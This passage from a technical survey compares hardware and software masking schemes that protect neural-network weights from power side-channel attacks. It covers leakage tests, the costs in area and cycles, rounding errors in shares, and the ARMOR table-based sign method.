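Suppose the first layer is secret and masked, and the second is public and unmasked. The attacker sends an image in which one pixel is 10 and all the others are 0. If a neuron's bias is −2, its total is 8 for a weight of +1 and −12 for a weight of −1. The activation therefore equals the secret weight, and the second layer receives it unmasked.

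The same pixel also affects other neurons' activations, so a real attacker would probably vary several pixels at random and test every combination of those pixels' weights. Dubey and colleagues attacked their own unmasked design this way, using eight pixels. The activations they predicted are the bits an unmasked second layer would read. If that layer has 64 neurons, it reads each activation 64 times per inference, which gives the attacker many chances to measure it.

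The comparison with AES is misleading. After a few rounds of AES, every bit depends on so much of the key that an attacker can't guess all of it. But in the first layer of a network, an attacker can remove a weight from the sum by setting the pixel it multiplies to 0.

Leaving only the output layer unmasked is less risky. It exposes the second hidden layer's activations, but an attacker can't predict those without the first layer's weights, which are still masked. The attacker also can't set some of a hidden layer's inputs to 0, because they are always +1 or −1. But the exposed activations still reveal much more about the network than the final digit does, and the masking proofs don't cover this case.

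If an owner retrains only the last layers of a public network, the unmasked layers come first and the problem doesn't arise, because the attacker could already compute the inputs to the first secret layer. A safe rule is to mask the first secret layer and every layer after it, but the library accepts any combination of switches, so developers have to know the rule themselves.

### Attacks and leakage tests

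Dubey and colleagues tested a network with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, ten outputs and 8,832 weights. They ran it on a SAKURA-G board at 10 MHz.

The researchers first attacked an activation with masking off. It depends on 64 weights, which have 2⁶⁴ possible settings, but they reduced this to 2⁸ = 256 by setting all but eight pixels to zero. The correct guess became statistically significant after 6,000 traces. With masking on, the same attack failed with 1 million traces, about 170 times as many.

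They then ran TVLA on four configurations, with a million traces in each set:

| Configuration | Unmasked layers | Where the t-scores crossed ±4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | All | Throughout |
| C2 | None | Input layer only |
| C3 | Second hidden layer | Input layer and second hidden layer |
| C4 | Output layer | Input layer and output layer |

The input layer crosses the threshold even when it is masked because, as in the earlier designs, the circuit loads unmasked pixels there. False alarms are less of a concern than in the BoMaNet test because a masked inference has about 127,000 samples, so fewer than one should cross the threshold by chance.

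C3 also tests a masked layer that follows an unmasked one. The coprocessor must give the unmasked activations new random shares before it multiplies them by secret weights. The paper doesn't explain how the coprocessor does this, but the masked output layer in C3 stayed within the threshold.

The test can't show that the first layer's weights are safe in C3, though. That layer's activations would leak while the second hidden layer is reading them, and the t-scores cross the threshold during that period anyway. TVLA doesn't distinguish a leak of the public layer's data from one that exposes the secret layer before it.

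The power traces also show the two hidden layers as separate bands. An unmasked layer takes half as long as a masked one, so an attacker who knows the layer sizes could probably tell which layers are masked.

### Size and speed

The complete system takes up 4,797 LUTs and 3,981 flip-flops:

| Part | LUTs | Flip-flops |
|---|---|---|
| Masked neural network unit | 2,883 | 3,118 |
| PicoRV32 processor | 1,400 | 649 |
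| Connection to the host computer | 263 | 176 |
| Instruction decoder for the coprocessor | 15 | 12 |
| Other | 143 | 9 |

The parts add up to slightly less than the reported totals. Even with its processor, the system uses about 15% fewer LUTs and 21% fewer flip-flops than ModuloNET. The paper doesn't explain why, but the smaller test network may have allowed narrower adders and counters.

An inference takes 4,997 cycles with all layers unmasked and 10,150 with all layers masked, about twice as many. This is mostly because the unmasked mode uses both accumulators to go faster. The masked network performs 8,832 additions at one per cycle, and everything else takes only about 1,300 cycles.

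To compare their designs, Dubey and colleagues scaled the cycle counts to a network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs. The programmable coprocessor would need about 467,000 cycles, about 14% more than the 410,000 for ModuloNET, which is a fixed design.

### Who may write the program

The protection works only if the device blocks unauthorised programs. An attacker who could load their own program could use it to switch off the masking, or to read the weights from the shared memory without any power analysis.

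Dubey and colleagues therefore assume that the device accepts only authenticated programs. The model's owner either writes the program or checks the source code of another developer, who then gets a token to load it. The researchers leave enforcement to a secure start-up mechanism in a separate layer of defence. So a developer can use the coprocessor without knowing the hardware, but needs the model owner's cooperation.

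### Beyond one-bit weights

The coprocessor runs only binarised networks. Dubey and colleagues describe how to extend it to convolutional networks with 8-bit weights and activations, but give no measurements of such a design.

The weighted sums would change little, because the circuit can multiply each arithmetic share by an unmasked weight separately. ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0, would replace the sign function. ModuloNET's thresholder does the same with negative scores, so the circuit would convert each total to Boolean shares and apply the same kind of gadget. For max pooling, the circuit would use the same kind of masked comparator and multiplexer as ModuloNET's output layer.

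This would need far more resources than the binary version. A sum of 784 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 12.8 million, so the worst case needs K = 2²⁵, compared with 2¹⁸ for binary weights. The circuit would also have to convert every neuron's total from arithmetic to Boolean shares, whereas ModuloNET does this only for its ten final scores. The paper doesn't describe how to scale these large totals back down to 8 bits for the next layer, a step that software designers have found difficult to mask.

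### Masking in software alone

Athanasiou and colleagues' C library runs on an ordinary processor and needs no special hardware. It handles convolution, max pooling and weights of any value that fits its fixed-point format. It also masks the weights, which Dubey and colleagues' designs do not.

Multiplying a masked input a by a masked weight b produces four products of shares. For a whole neuron, the library computes

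c₀ = −r + Σ (a₀b₁ + a₁b₀)

c₁ = r + Σ (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)

For example, let a = 3 have the shares 5 and 14 modulo 16, let b = −1 have the shares 6 and 9, and let r = 7. Then c₀ = −7 + 45 + 84 = 122, which is 10 modulo 16, and c₁ = 7 + 30 + 126 = 163, which is 3. The two add up to 13, which represents −3.

One random number, r, is enough for the whole sum because the program starts with r, so every subtotal contains it. The compiler must preserve this order. If it computed a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ first and added r later, the processor would briefly hold an unmasked mixture of both shares. The coprocessor's users don't face this problem, because the hardware fixes the order of its masked operations.

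Drawing a new mask for every weight is slow. A layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons would need about 406,000 random numbers per inference. Athanasiou and colleagues reduced this to nine by using the same masks throughout a layer, and proved that each intermediate value on its own still reveals nothing. They measured a BNN with 512 hidden neurons:

| Version | Cycles per image |
|---|---|
| Unmasked | 3.6 million |
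| Masked, new random numbers throughout | 114.3 million |
| Masked, with reused random numbers | 19.7 million |

But reusing a mask can be risky on a real processor. If all the weights in a layer share a mask m, the program stores w₁ − m, w₂ − m and so on. When one masked weight replaces another in a register, no bits change if the two weights are equal. In a BNN, this could reveal where the weights change from +1 to −1. This risk follows from the published equations, but Athanasiou and colleagues leave leaks from register transitions outside their analysis.

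The TVLA tests ran on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller, using a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. First-order tests found no leak in a million traces, with or without reused random numbers. A second-order test found a leak, as expected with two shares. A PC generated the random numbers and shares in advance, so the tests didn't cover that step.

The library would take about 42 times as many cycles as the coprocessor. Dubey and colleagues describe the software figure as a microcontroller result, but Athanasiou and colleagues measured it on a desktop Intel processor running at 3.4 GHz. The library would finish in about 6 milliseconds on that processor, while the coprocessor would take about 47 milliseconds at its test speed of 10 MHz.

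The BNN would not fit on the microcontroller used for the leakage test. The library stores each weight as two 32-bit shares, so the network's 406,528 weights take up about 3.3 megabytes, and the chip has 1 megabyte of flash memory. At one bit each, the weights would take up only about 51 kilobytes.

### Rounding errors in shares

Multiplying two of the library's fixed-point numbers can also give the wrong answer. The product has twice as many fractional bits, so the program has to drop the extra ones, and the error comes from doing this to each share separately.

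Suppose the numbers have eight bits and the program has to drop four. The value 35 should become 2, because 35/16 is about 2.2. The library shifts the first share right by four bits. For the second, it negates the share, shifts it and negates it again. The result depends on how the random number happened to split the value:

| Shares of 35 | After dropping four bits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 91 | 12 and 246 | 2 |
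| 208 and 83 | 13 and 246 | 3 |
| 20 and 15 | 1 and 241 | −14 |

The second row is off by one, which rarely matters. The third is completely wrong because the two shares didn't wrap around when added. With the library's 32-bit numbers and the settings its designers chose, the probability of an error this large is at most about 1 in 33,000 for each neuron.

Masking changed accuracy by between −0.33 and +0.19 percentage points across all the networks that Athanasiou and colleagues tested. Their BNN was 57.61% accurate on MNIST before masking, so its low accuracy comes mainly from the network itself.

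### Finding the sign with small tables

In *ARMOR*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a faster software method for BNNs. They report a 42% performance improvement over Athanasiou and colleagues' library. They also remove masking gadgets that reduce accuracy. A BNN's totals are whole numbers, so it doesn't need the error-prone rounding step.

ARMOR focuses on the activation function and on argmax, the step that picks the highest score. Both depend on finding the sign of a masked number. Kim, Shin and Jung, who wrote ARMOR with one other co-author, describe the activation in a patent application, *Method and System for Side Channel Countermeasure for Activation Function* (2026). Like MaskedNet's chain of LUTs, the method follows the carries that would occur if the program added the two shares. It processes two bits at a time using small tables in memory.

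The first table gives the carry from the lowest two bits, the second handles each pair in the middle, and the third gives the sign from the top pair. Each lookup needs bits from both shares, x − r and r, so the program first XORs the bits of x − r with another random number. A further random bit masks each table's output. These masks are built into the tables, so the program must prepare new tables when it changes the masks.

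For example, let x be −9 in a six-bit format, where it becomes 55. If r is 29, the other share is 26. In binary, the shares are 01 11 01 and 01 10 10. Suppose the random number for the inputs is 11 and the random bit for the outputs is 1:

| Bits | From x − r | After XOR with 11 | From r | Masked carry in | Actual result | Table output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest pair | 10 | 01 | 01 | none | Carry 0 | 1 |
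| Middle pair | 10 | 01 | 11 | 1 | Carry 1 | 0 |
| Top pair | 01 | 10 | 01 | 0 | Sign 1 | 0 |

The final output is 0 and its mask is 1, so the sign bit is 1 and x is negative. The program then converts the result to arithmetic shares of −1 or +1 for the next layer. A 32-bit total would take 16 lookups, whereas Athanasiou and colleagues' conversion repeats a longer series of operations 31 times.

Argmax can use the same tables if the program compares scores as MaskedNet does, by subtracting their shares separately and finding the sign of the difference. Athanasiou and colleagues' basic network stops before argmax and outputs its scores as shares. A developer who recombined those shares to find the highest score would expose the output layer, just as an unmasked layer exposes the one before it.

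By Athanasiou and colleagues' operation counts, activations make up only about 3% of the arithmetic in a hidden layer of this size, and almost all the rest is multiplication and addition. Much of the 42% gain must therefore come from changes other than a faster activation function, unless memory access distorts the comparison. Even with 42% fewer cycles, the software would need about 11 million per image, 24 times the estimate for the coprocessor.

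Masking doesn't reduce ARMOR's accuracy. According to the instructions for the *ARMOR* code, a run on 10,000 MNIST images should show no difference between masked and unmasked results in either layer. The network labels 89.03% of the images correctly.

Kim and colleagues' patent application includes two TVLA leakage results, one with the random numbers fixed at zero and one with them switched on. The public code includes no power traces and measures accuracy and clock cycles on a desktop-type processor, so it can't show whether the method is secure on an embedded device.

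### Processors with hidden registers

Zeitschner and Moradi (2026) point out in *CoMEMS* that manufacturers usually keep their processors' internal designs secret. This is a problem for software masking because, even if a program keeps two shares in separate variables, the processor can bring them together in an internal register that the developer doesn't know about.

More complex processors make this worse. In *Masking Out of Order*, Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede (2026) studied masked cryptographic software on processors that reorder instructions to save time. They found leaks, and the security of the same program varied with the clock frequency. They suggest running such software only at tested frequencies.

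A developer who masks a network in software has to know a lot about the hardware or test each device for leaks. Dubey and colleagues spare the developer most of this work by doing the masked arithmetic in a circuit outside the processor. The circuit still needs testing on each new chip, but the hardware designer can do that once for all the developers who use it.

### What developers can download

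The software is easier to obtain than the coprocessor. Athanasiou and colleagues have published their C library on GitLab. Shin and colleagues released the ARMOR code in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The code has an "Artifacts Available" badge from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). According to IACR's *TCHES 2026 Artifacts* (2026), this badge certifies only that the files are available, not that they work correctly.

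The coprocessor design uses open-source components for the processor and the connection to the host computer, but the paper gives no download link for the masked circuit, the C library or the modified compiler tools. Before a developer could use the coprocessor, someone would have to rebuild the hardware from the published description, as Mehta and colleagues had to do with ModuloNET.
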